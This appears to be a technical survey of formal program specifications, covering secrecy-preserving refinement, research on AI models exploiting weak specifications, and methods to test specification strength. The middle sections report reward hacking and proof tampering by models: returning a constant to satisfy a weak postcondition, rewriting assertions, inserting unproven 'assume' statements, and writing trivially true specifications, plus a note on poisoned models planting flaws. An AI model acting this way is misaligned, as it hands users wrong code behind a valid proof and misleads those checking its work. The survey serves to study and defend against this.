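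That rule is too strict for many specifications. "Return any digit" violates it because two runs can have different outputs. Generalised noninterference allows such choices. It requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. But a refinement can remove the third run and keep the other two, so refinement doesn't always preserve the property. A developer who wants to leave choices open and keep secrets needs a different notion of refinement.

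Morgan tracks the secrets that an attacker can't yet rule out, and accepts a refinement only if the attacker still can't rule out any of them. In the digit example, all ten values of h remain possible under "return any digit". Returning the remainder when h is divided by 2 leaves five, and returning h leaves one, so Morgan's rule rejects both programs. Mantel instead provides refinement operations that adjust the designer's changes to preserve secrecy. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires each refinement to preserve the conditions from which secrecy follows. Coglio's *Pop-Refinement* (2025) uses specifications that describe the program's text as well as its behaviour, so they can include hyperproperties and limits on running time and memory use from the start.

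### Choices made by an untrusted author

Whoever writes the code makes every choice that the specification leaves open. An honest programmer usually chooses whatever is fast or convenient, but an untrusted author can base the choice on anything the code can reach, including data not mentioned in the specification. The proof that the code meets the specification will still be valid, because the specification permits every option. Jaeger and Hardin, who consider malicious developers, write that a partial specification "cannot enforce security" and that people easily underestimate how much freedom it gives.

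The software's author could now be an AI model that somebody has tampered with. De Moura warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could put subtle flaws into all the software the model writes, and calls a formal specification the defence. This is right about behaviour that the specification restricts, but the round-trip property allows infinitely many valid encodings of a message and doesn't restrict how a compressor chooses among them.

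One precaution is to give the code no access to secrets. The output of an ordinary Lean function depends only on its arguments, so a compressor written as one can't put another user's password into a file unless the caller passes it the password. For B, Jaeger and Hardin similarly suggest specifying the result as a fixed function of named public data. They add that this restricts only the result, so a program that can read the secret could still make its running time depend on it.

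A specification that permits only one output has the same limitation. *Djinnlang* describes a language that requires such specifications, but still lists timing leaks and code that is deliberately slow on some inputs as dangers. It leaves limits on resource use to future versions and says the most timing-sensitive cryptography will probably remain out of scope.

### Proofs that allow choices but protect secrets

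Conoly and colleagues show how to leave a choice open without letting it depend on a secret. In their example, a program reads a username u and a passphrase s. The username may leak, but the passphrase may not. In simplified form, the specification is

∃ f. ∀ u, s. leakage(u, s) = f(u)

A single function f must predict the leakage trace from the username alone, whatever the passphrase is. The specification doesn't prescribe f, so the programmer keeps some freedom. The quantifier for f must come before the one for the passphrase, because if f could differ for each passphrase, it could return that passphrase, and a program that leaked it would pass. With this form, the prover also doesn't have to compare two runs explicitly, because each run only has to match f's prediction.

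The compiler also makes choices, such as where in memory to put temporary data, and those must not depend on secrets either. Conoly and colleagues therefore prove that their compiler preserves the guarantee. They apply it to core cryptographic routines, compiled from a C-like language to machine code for RISC-V, an open processor standard.

Lau and colleagues also address the design of the processor. A processor standard may let the hardware respond to an interrupt, a signal from another device, after any instruction. A processor that responded immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would meet this standard but leak the bit. Lau and colleagues require the timing of the response to depend only on public information, but let the designer choose how. Similarly, they let a multiplier finish early when one of its inputs is zero, provided its timing reveals nothing else about the inputs. Programmers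 must then keep secrets out of that multiplier if revealing whether an input is zero would reveal too much.

The result is a machine-checked theorem that Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, reveals none of its secrets through its cycle-by-cycle timing when it runs on a processor that predicts branches. The theorem is stated without the leakage trace or the rules that connect the program to the processor, so a mistake in those rules couldn't make it misleading. *SCHERI* (2026) has a related theorem for another processor design that executes instructions based on guesses: if two runs have the same public data and the same instruction-level leakage, the hardware leaks nothing further.

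The Salsa20 proof is for a small processor with a minimal instruction set, running one thread at a time. It doesn't cover differences in power consumption, timing within a clock cycle or attackers with physical access to the machine.

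## What AI models do when the specification is weak

A partial specification often permits a program that is easier to write than the one the user wanted. In specification exploitation, an AI model writes a program that satisfies a weak specification without doing the intended task. Models do this most clearly after training that rewards them for passing a verifier. Models also produce weak results by mistake, and it can be hard to tell whether a single case is exploitation or a mistake.

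### Training a model to pass the verifier

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write Dafny programs. The tasks came from the part of Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark based on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each prompt described a task in English and gave a formal specification. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions or made Dafny skip the proof.

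The model wrote eight programs for each task, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. After about 11 passes through the training tasks, the average reward on 265 separate test tasks had risen from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Little of the final reward came from programs that only compiled, because at least 53% of the programs verified even if every unverified program compiled.

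Tan then read the model's programs for five of the test tasks. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition was only

result ≥ 0

and the model's entire program was a line that set the result to 0. The program has a valid proof but doesn't solve the problem in the English description.

In another task, Farm-area, the specification included a helper function with the answer in it:

RemainingFarmArea(a, b) = a × b − a − b + 1

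The postcondition required the result to equal this function's value, and the model's program called the function. Tan counts this as exploitation too, because the model didn't have to work out the solution. That is a problem for somebody trying to teach a model to program, but a user would have no reason to complain, because the program returns the only output the postcondition allows for each input. If the formula were wrong, whoever wrote the task would be at fault.

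Tasks with easy answers also have a large influence on this kind of training. If all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Counting only success and failure, and supposing that each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For a hard task with p = 1%, this is about 8%. If a task accepts a constant and the model tries a constant half the time, it is 99%. Early in training, the model therefore learns mostly from tasks that are easy or easy to exploit.

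Tan did not measure how much of the gain came from exploitation, and five tasks are too few for an estimate. To remove the bad tasks, Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. Scores on the remaining tasks were much lower.

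| Tasks | Model size (parameters) | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, unfiltered | 7 billion | Average reward, one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion | Average reward, one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered, with error messages between attempts | 30 billion | Tasks verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The drop doesn't measure exploitation either, because the filter removed easy tasks as well as badly specified ones, and most of the filtered tasks came from sources other than APPS. Tan's abstract also reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those figures come from different models and measures. The fairer comparison uses only the larger model, which went from 5.4% to 31.1% with training.

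### Models that can change what they have to prove

Tan gave the model no reward if it edited the specification. Without such a check, a model can pass by proving something other than the original specification. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 630 C programs containing assertions, which are statements that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain line. The models had to add the annotations that an automatic prover needs to confirm the assertions, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. The models returned the whole program, so they could also change the code or the assertions.

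One program contained an assertion that a[i], an element of an array, is 0. A model rewrote the assertion to allow a[i] to be 1 if i, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, is greater than 250. Xu and colleagues call this cheating. The new assertion is equivalent to the old one, because i is always below 100,000 in this program and the exception therefore never applies. But the model avoided proving that the exception never applies, which was the point of the exercise.

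Xu and colleagues counted an answer as changed if the code's structure differed from the original or if an original assertion was missing. Between 9% and 73% of answers were changed, depending on the model and the set of programs. These rates include harmless edits, such as replacing a global variable with a named constant, so they don't measure how often models weakened an assertion. Rejecting all changed answers lowered the models' success rates by about a fifth on average.

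Models that reasoned before answering made fewer changes on average, 31% against 41% on the newer programs. This difference may reflect which models were in each group. Of the four models tested both with and without reasoning, two made fewer changes with reasoning and two made more.

A model can also leave the specification alone and fake the proof. Verus and Dafny have an "assume" statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), the statement is for trusted facts about things outside the verified code, such as hardware and libraries. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows an AI-written proof for a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The last line of the proof assumes that every number is below the threshold. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model asked to annotate a loop instead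 changed where the loop starts.

These tricks work even against a complete specification, so preventing them takes a separate check for edits and assumptions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, build one into the reward for training:

- A verified program with the original specification scores between 2 and 3.
- An honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1.
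- A program that verifies only after a change to the specification scores between −1 and 0.
- A program that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less.

Under this scoring, a model gets a higher score for failing honestly than for tampering. But the program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing would get the maximum score of 3, because it makes no changes or assumptions.

### Models that write the specification

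A model that writes the specification can make the proof easy by specifying very little. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and trained them to write the specifications. At first, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove, and some of their postconditions were trivially true, such as "abc" = "abc".

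One of the programs looks for a princess, marked "p", in an n × n grid. The reference specification requires the program to return the position of a square containing "p". A model trained on the verifier's verdict wrote a postcondition requiring only that both coordinates lie between −1 and n − 1. A program that always returns the top left corner would satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification written by another AI model. For their largest model, the share of outputs that verified fell from 92.6% to 85.9%, but the share with specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 37.3% to 55.3%. Because the two versions started from the same model and differed only in the reward, much of the earlier weakness came from rewarding verification alone.

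Yan and colleagues also analysed 115 failures from a smaller model trained with the added reward. Sixty had weak specifications, 51 had specifications that Dafny could not verify, and 4 had trivial ones, such as the postcondition "true". They conclude that the model's main problem was the difficulty of the task and that cheating was rare. This is reasonable for that model, but the added reward had already discouraged trivial specifications, so the low count is weak evidence about models trained without it. Some of the 60 specifications counted as weak may not be, because the category includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons.

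*Re:Form* starts from existing code. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write both the specification and the code for 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects. AI auditors tried to find faults in each specification and accepted 56% of the specifications, averaged over three verification tools.

The most common fault was leaving out part of what the issue required, which happened in 42.5% of the specifications. Fixing an issue often means changing several functions, and the model might specify only some of them. It specified those fairly well, and at most 6% of the specifications accepted a buggy version of a function they covered.

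These gaps cancelled out the benefit of verification. Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues without a specification, and between 84% and 86% when it had to write its own and verify code against it. With a correct specification supplied, it resolved about 95%. Part of that gain, which Ma, Mikek and colleagues estimate at less than half, came from the specification revealing which functions to change.

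### Exploitation or honest error

A specification can lack a clause because of exploitation or an honest mistake, so a single error may not show which occurred. A large set of errors is more informative, because exploitation always makes the proof easier, while honest mistakes should sometimes make it harder.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models translate programming problems into formal specifications, gives examples of both from GPT-5.3-Codex. One problem asks for the rectangle with the smallest squared perimeter relative to its area. The model's specification accepted any rectangle that could be built, which makes the proof easier. Another problem guarantees that certain pairs of numbers have no common factor. The model's specification required only that the numbers in each pair not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A model looking for an easy proof would have no reason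 to loosen this precondition, because the program would then have to handle inputs that the problem rules out.

Opus 4.8 also made errors in both directions, with 13% of its specifications rejecting correct behaviour. *Re:Form*'s failure analysis found errors in both directions too, including 51 specifications that claimed more than Dafny could prove. Under the original reward in *Re:Form*, however, specifications kept getting weaker during training as more of them verified, as would be expected if the model were exploiting the reward.

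Even this pattern can arise without training. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a synthetic dataset had preconditions and postconditions that are always true, and calls this a sign of reward hacking. But generating many specifications and keeping those that verify will also yield too many trivial ones, because trivial specifications always verify and ambitious ones often don't.

None of this shows that a model understood the task and chose to avoid it. In Tan's experiment, returning 0 earned the full reward, so training would have made it more common whether or not the model understood the English description. Xu and colleagues write that a model was "trying to pass the evaluation", but they are inferring that motive from the altered assertion. The models in *Re:Form* wrote no reasoning before their answers, so there is no record of why they produced a weak postcondition.

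A more direct test would give the model the same task with a strict postcondition. If it then wrote a correct program, lack of ability could not explain why its earlier program returned a constant. If it failed, the constant may have been the best it could do.

Whether the model makes an honest error or exploits the weak specification, the harm to the user is the same, because the program does the wrong thing and has a valid proof. The distinction matters more for prediction. As models improve, honest errors should become rarer, but exploitation may become more common if developers keep rewarding verification alone.

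### Newer models

Most of the evidence that AI models exploit weak specifications comes from older or smaller models. Tan and *Re:Form* used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and every model in *LiveFMBench* came out before 21 December 2025.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about tampering by newer models. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to add the missing annotations to Dafny programs, a task similar to the one in *LiveFMBench*. An answer counted only if it verified, left the specification intact and contained no forbidden assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 90.7% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 95.4%. Even if tampering caused every failure, it would have affected only 9.3% and 4.6% of the tasks, respectively.

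These rates are at or below the low end of the 9% to 73% range in *LiveFMBench*, but the comparison is loose. The *LiveFMBench* figures also include changes to the code, and its models had to answer in a single response, whereas Sonnet and Opus could check their work for tampering before submitting it.

These results don't show whether a newer model would return 0 for Cowbell Packing. A capable model could read the English description and write a program that solves the real problem, and that program would also satisfy the weak postcondition. Both programs count as successes, so a verification rate can't show which one the model wrote.

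## How to test whether a specification says enough

It is impossible to prove that a specification matches what its author intended, because a proof relates formal statements, such as a program and its specification, and an intention isn't a formal statement. As Lahiri points out, only the user can judge whether a specification is right.

A solver can compare a specification with a trusted one for the same task, if one exists. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 107 verified specifications of Java programs, all written by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Thirty-seven of them (35%) covered fewer inputs than the human-written version, allowed more outputs, or both. One postcondition required only that the result lie between Java's smallest and largest integers, which is true of every Java integer. But the trusted specification could also be wrong, and a user who already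 had one would not need another. Other methods look for particular cases that a specification gets wrong.

### Two kinds of error

A specification can accept wrong behaviour or reject right behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* illustrates both with a search task. The program receives a sorted array and a number, and must return the leftmost position of that number, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. Each of these four specifications has a different fault:

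| Fault | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The precondition checks only the array's length | It accepts the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | It rejects −1 as the answer when 24 is absent |
| The postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

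The fourth fault is dangerous because a program can return the wrong position and still be proved to meet the specification. The third is easier to discover, since no program can satisfy the specification when the number is absent.

For preconditions, by contrast, rejecting too much is more dangerous than accepting too much. If the precondition rejects arrays with repeated elements, a verified program may crash on them. If it accepts unsorted arrays, a correct binary search will fail to verify, and somebody will probably trace the failure to the precondition. The first and fourth faults make the specification too weak, while the second and third make it too strong.

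Researchers call these errors failures of "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which term names which error. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behavior, while *Verus-SpecGym* calls one sound if it never accepts incorrect behavior.

### Running a specification on known answers

The most direct test checks a specification against pairs of inputs and outputs that somebody has already labelled right or wrong. It reports any pair labelled wrong that the specification allows, and any pair labelled right that it rules out.

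*Verus-SpecGym* tests specifications against example inputs and outputs for 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Contestants there can try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, called hacks. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid, the attacked program's output becomes an example of a right or wrong answer, as judged by Codeforces' checker. The average task has 80 valid and 21 invalid inputs, and 78 right and 55 wrong outputs.

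A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally run. The evaluator first tries to prove, using the verifier, that the formula accepts or rejects each case. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator translates the formula into an ordinary Rust program and runs that. This works when every "for all" in the formula covers a finite range, such as the positions in an array.

In results from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. All the leading companies have released newer models since, so these scores are probably out of date.

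The wrong answers made a large difference to the results. If only valid inputs and right outputs had counted, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. For almost a fifth of the tasks, it wrote a specification that accepted everything it should have but also something it shouldn't have. Often the model understood the problem well enough to solve it. It had solved 153 of the 187 wrongly specified problems for which the researchers had Python results.

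GPT-5.3-Codex also reviewed its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26%) in which the tests had found an error.

Testing a specification on known answers requires good examples of wrong answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, made ten wrong outputs for each of 164 short Python tasks by making small changes to a correct program. These outputs exposed no flaws in any specification that had passed the tests with correct outputs. The Codeforces problems are harder, which may explain some of the difference, but people had also designed the hacks to break programs that looked correct.

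Yang and colleagues used Rocq, a proof language in which many specifications can't be run, so an AI model had to prove that each specification accepted the right outputs. The best model's specifications passed on 28% of the tasks. When the same model attempted the proofs for expert-written specifications, only 30% passed. The 28% therefore measures the model's ability to write proofs more than the quality of its specifications.

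Lahiri's version changes correct outputs directly and needs no program, so it can test a specification before anyone writes code. A changed output may happen to be correct too, so the score is the fraction of changed outputs that the specification rejects. This method exposed the missing "only if" in GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two arrays, and it found other specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled.

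### Altering a correct program

Mutation testing starts with a specification and a program believed to be correct. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a deleted line. It then runs the verifier on every mutant. If a mutant still passes, the specification may not cover whatever the change affected.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built such a tool for Dafny, called *MutDafny*. It makes 40 kinds of change, some based on past bug fixes in Dafny projects. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications.

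A surviving mutant doesn't always reveal a weakness in the specification, because the change may not affect what the program does. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is "i < 10" or "i ≠ 10". Dafny may also reject a mutant because the change breaks the proof that a loop ends, even though the specification would have allowed the mutant's output. A high proportion of rejected mutants can therefore make a specification look stronger than it is.

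*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of harmless changes by running each surviving mutant alongside the original program until their outputs differ. The result is a certificate of weakness, which contains a second program that satisfies the specification and an input on which its output differs from the original's. Anyone can check the certificate with Dafny without trusting the search that produced it.

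In one example, a program counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462, but a mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification. The specification was labelled strong in the benchmark, although it has the same flaw that Tan's model exploited in the Cowbell Packing task.

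Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 methods (Dafny's term for procedures) from two benchmarks and found that 85% of the specifications allow more than one output for some input. So do 70% of the specifications labelled strong in the single-method files from the benchmark VeriEquivBench. Allowing several outputs isn't always a fault, and a specification that allows only one may require the wrong one.

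Weaknesses of this kind also occur in large verified systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. In that study, researchers disabled the code that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered system still passed verification.

Specifications need such tests even when AI agents agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies mutation testing to specifications of eligibility rules that the agents had already agreed on.

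*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for 108 real software libraries. Each specification had to accept the original library's outputs. The researchers then made altered versions of the library, called mutants, and counted how many the specification rejected, while an AI reviewer looked for trivial requirements. On average, the specifications rejected 98.6% of the mutants. However, the researchers kept revising each set of specifications until it reached a minimum score, and half of that score was based on the rejection rate. The specifications may do less well against mistakes that the mutation tools don't make.

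### Specifications copied from faulty programs

Mutation testing gives misleading results if the original program is wrong. If somebody writes the specification by reading buggy code, the specification may describe the buggy behaviour exactly. It will then reject every mutant that behaves differently, including one that fixes the bug, and get a perfect score.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (autumn 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI models write faithful specifications when the program they are given may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs for 500 competition problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. The models received the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification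 fail.

Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the others were not dangerous, because they had syntax errors or failed verification for some other reason. With specifications by GPT-5.5, the strongest model, 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed verification. In 27 of these, the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak. For the other two models, the split between these two faults was more even.

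The figure of a quarter is probably too low for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running tests, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's unclassified. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method found only seven. The researchers had also turned off the models' ability to reason before answering.

GPT-5.5's specifications verified for 37% of correct programs when it was given only the code, and for 25% when it was also given the problem description. One program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond shape. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded. Given the description too, it defined the shape step by step, following the description, and the solver couldn't prove that the formula matched this definition. The successful proof showed only that the program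 computes the formula written in it, so the higher verification rate here was not a sign of better specifications.

### Translating the specification back

To avoid copying the program's mistakes, a tester can compare the specification with the original request. The simplest way is to show both to an AI model and ask whether they agree. But reading "sort a list" first may bias the model toward treating the specification as a description of sorting and missing what it leaves out.

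*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) divides the test between two models. The first receives the specification without the request and describes in English what the specification guarantees. The second receives this description and the request, but not the specification, and reports whether the two mean the same thing and any difference it finds.

In one test, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The specification instead requires the result to equal the part of the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. One model describes this as all the elements except the last. A second model can then easily compare that description with the request to remove the first element.

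Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. Only 362 were Dafny specifications, and the rest were mathematical theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. All the faulty Dafny specifications still passed verification. A judge could do well just by spotting edited statements, so the researchers also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning.

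Each score below is the average of two percentages: the share of faithful statements that the method accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck, with the same list | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

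The method caught 6 to 9 percentage points more of the faulty statements when the request was hidden from the first model.

Most of claimcheck's improvement over a single model with the list came from fewer false alarms. It caught slightly more of the faulty Dafny specifications than the single model did (94.5% against 92.3%), but fewer of the faulty Lean statements (88.4% against 95.9%). A user who mainly wants to avoid weak specifications would gain less than one might expect from the table.

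The benefit also depends on the judge. The scores in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single model given the list already scored between 92 and 96, and a version of claimcheck in which the judge also saw the specification changed this by less than one point. Direct review by newer models may therefore miss fewer errors than GPT-5.3-Codex did in May. However, the test is fairly easy because the statements are short and most of the faulty ones in Isabelle and Rocq assert the opposite of the right theorem.

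Back-translation can't resolve an ambiguity that is in both the user's request and the English translation of the specification. For example, people sometimes use "positive" to include zero. If both texts use the word, they will match even when the specification excludes zero and the user meant to include it.

### Asking the user

A tool can resolve such an ambiguity by asking the user about a specific case. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from one request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it.

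*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines questions with back-translation. Its tool, Monty, uses an AI model to generate several formal versions of a sentence about a Java program. It discards those whose back-translations don't match the sentence clause by clause. From the rest, it picks the best version that the program satisfies in tests and the best one that the program violates, then asks about a case where the two differ. Keeping a version that the program violates is useful because the program itself may be wrong.

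One test sentence requires that inserting an element at a valid position in a list leaves the new element at that position. Two formal versions of this sentence look equivalent, but one causes an error if the inserted element is "null", Java's value for "no object". Monty's question is therefore about inserting null.

Such questions came up in only nine of the 416 main tasks for each of two models. Monty chose the right version all nine times with one model and seven times with the other. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with a program that knew the right answer, whereas real users may misread a question or not know what they want in an unusual case.

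Both tools ask questions only where the candidate specifications differ. If every formal version of "sort this list" leaves out the requirement to keep the same elements, they will all accept an empty list as output, and Monty will not ask about it.

### Testing the round-trip property

The earlier example with four messages and eight codewords is small enough to test every mutant. Suppose the encoder gives A, B, C and D the codewords 000, 001, 010 and 011, and the decoder returns an error on the other four. There are 60 ways to change one entry in either program, and the round-trip property catches 44 of them. The second law, encode(decode(y)) = y, catches the other 16.

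| Change | Number of mutants | Caught by the round trip | Caught by both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder gives one message a different codeword | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| The decoder gives a different result for a used codeword | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| The decoder returns a message for an unused codeword | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The 16 survivors correspond to the hostile inputs of a real decoder. A Deflate decompressor without its check on copy distances would also survive the round trip. The second law can't be used to catch this error because Deflate breaks that law by design, so a tester would need a theorem about every string.

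Changing one entry at a time also never produces mistakes that cancel out, such as the earlier swap of the codewords for B and C in both programs. A tester would have to change the encoder and the decoder together to create such a mutant, which would then satisfy both laws.

*Verus-SpecGym* also uses a round trip to prepare its tests, so it can miss similar errors. An AI agent wrote a parser to turn each Codeforces test into Rust values and a printer to turn the values back into text. The researchers accepted the pair only if every test came back unchanged. This check catches a parser that drops a number. But if the parser swaps two numbers and the printer swaps them back, the pair would pass and the specification would be tested on the wrong values.

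Known answers are of little use for testing the round-trip property. The property describes how two programs work together, so a single codeword and its message can neither satisfy nor violate it. A sample file from another compressor can still show that the decompressor is wrong, but this tests the program rather than the specification.

Back-translation would give something like "decoding an encoded message returns the original message". If the user asked for a Deflate library that handles damaged files safely, a judge should notice that the description mentions neither Deflate nor damaged files. If the user asked only to compress files without losing data, the description matches the request, and the judge can't tell that the user forgot to ask about damaged files.

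A tool could reveal a gap in a specification by looking for two decoders that both satisfy the round trip but disagree on some string, then having the user choose the right result. For Ethereum's format, the choice might be whether [129, 5] should decode to the byte 5 or give an error. The tool would find that disagreement only if at least one candidate decoder rejected the string, and Coglio's first decoder accepted it.

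## Specifications that permit only one output

A person can demand a proof that no two decoders that meet the specification disagree, instead of searching for a pair that does. This is the strongest remedy for the choices that a partial specification leaves open, and *Djinnlang* (September 2026) requires it. In its language, also called Djinnlang, people write only specifications. A translator turns each one into Dafny statements, an AI model writes the program and the proofs, and Dafny checks them.

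Let pre(x) mean that the input x meets the precondition, and q(x, o) that the specification accepts the output o for that input. Every function must satisfy two conditions. The first is unambiguity:

∀ x, o₁, o₂. pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

The second is existence:

∀ x. pre(x) ⇒ ∃ o. q(x, o)

Unambiguity means that each input has at most one acceptable output, and existence means that it has at least one. A specification needs both to permit exactly one output for each input. The postcondition "false" satisfies unambiguity because it accepts no output, and "true" satisfies existence because it accepts every output.

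Both conditions apply to the specification, not the program. A program that always returns 4 is predictable, but the specification "return any digit" still accepts ten outputs, so it fails the first condition. Dafny has a narrower rule about programs. As Leino explains in *Compiling Hilbert's ε operator*, its expressions must be deterministic, but its statements need not be. In the bug report *The value of a let-such-that expression must be uniquely determined*, Dafny rejects a function that picks some item from a set but accepts the same line in a method. A Dafny function's postcondition can still allow many outputs.

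Compiling specifications into programs is an older idea. *Complete functional synthesis* (Kuncak, Mayer and colleagues, 2010) describes procedures that always find a program if one exists, but only for certain classes of specification. An AI model can attempt any specification but may fail.

### Finding the largest number in a list

Djinnlang's introductory example is a function that returns the largest number r in a list of integers. The precondition is that the list has at least one element, and the specification has two lines:

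r ∈ list

∀ x ∈ list. x ≤ r

To prove that the specification permits at most one output, suppose that o₁ and o₂ are both acceptable. Then o₁ ≤ o₂, because o₁ is in the list and no element exceeds o₂. By the same reasoning, o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal. An acceptable output exists for every nonempty list, by induction. In a list of one element, that element is the largest, and after adding another element, the largest is either the new one or the old largest.

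Removing any part breaks one of the proofs. Without the first line, the specification would accept 100 for the list [3, 7]. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a Dafny specification with this fault, which accepts any sufficiently large number. Without the second line, it would accept 3 as well as 7. Without the precondition, the existence proof fails, because an empty list has no element for r to equal.

The two conditions don't detect a precondition that excludes too much, because they apply only to inputs that meet it. If no input meets the precondition, both conditions hold trivially. Silva and colleagues therefore check for this case in their own test of unambiguity. They ask Dafny to prove "false" from the precondition, and reject the specification if Dafny succeeds.

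### Testing other specifications for a second output

A similar test works for specifications in ordinary verification languages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, present a tool in which AI agents write specifications for C programs. To test a specification, the tool calls the function f twice on the same input and asks a verifier to prove that the results are equal:

m := f(x), n := f(x), assert m = n

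To check whether the specification of a function f permits only one output for each input, a verifier can try to prove that two calls to f with the same input return the same result. Even if f is deterministic, the verifier can prove this only if the specification leaves one possible result, because it uses only the specification. If the proof fails, an agent uses the details of the failure to strengthen the specification.

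A proof can fail even when the specification is unambiguous. Silva and colleagues, who use the same test in Dafny, found 587 unambiguous specifications among their 3,910. Dafny proved 515 of them unambiguous without help, in a median of 2.6 seconds. The other 72 needed extra proof steps, often an induction, and an AI agent wrote almost all of these steps. In one case, the specification fixed the length of a sequence and every element in it, but Dafny did not prove automatically that two such sequences must be equal.

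*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes an easier check, which looks for a second acceptable output by trying random values and small changes to the intended one. Finding one proves that the specification is ambiguous, but the search can miss a second output that exists.

### Parsing as the inverse of printing

Djinnlang's designers apply the rule to a small encoder and decoder. The encoder prints an integer as text, and the decoder parses the text back into an integer.

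The printer's specification gives the length of the text and every digit. Digit k, counting from the right and starting at 0, is i / 10ᵏ, rounded down, modulo 10. Negative numbers get a minus sign in front. The designers also add lines requiring every digit to lie between 0 and 9. The formula already implies this, but the redundancy can expose mistakes. If somebody writes "modulo 100" by accident, the formula will sometimes give a number above 9. That contradicts the extra lines, so the existence proof will fail.

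The parser's specification doesn't mention digits at all:

- If s is the printed form of some integer r, return r.
- Otherwise, return an error.

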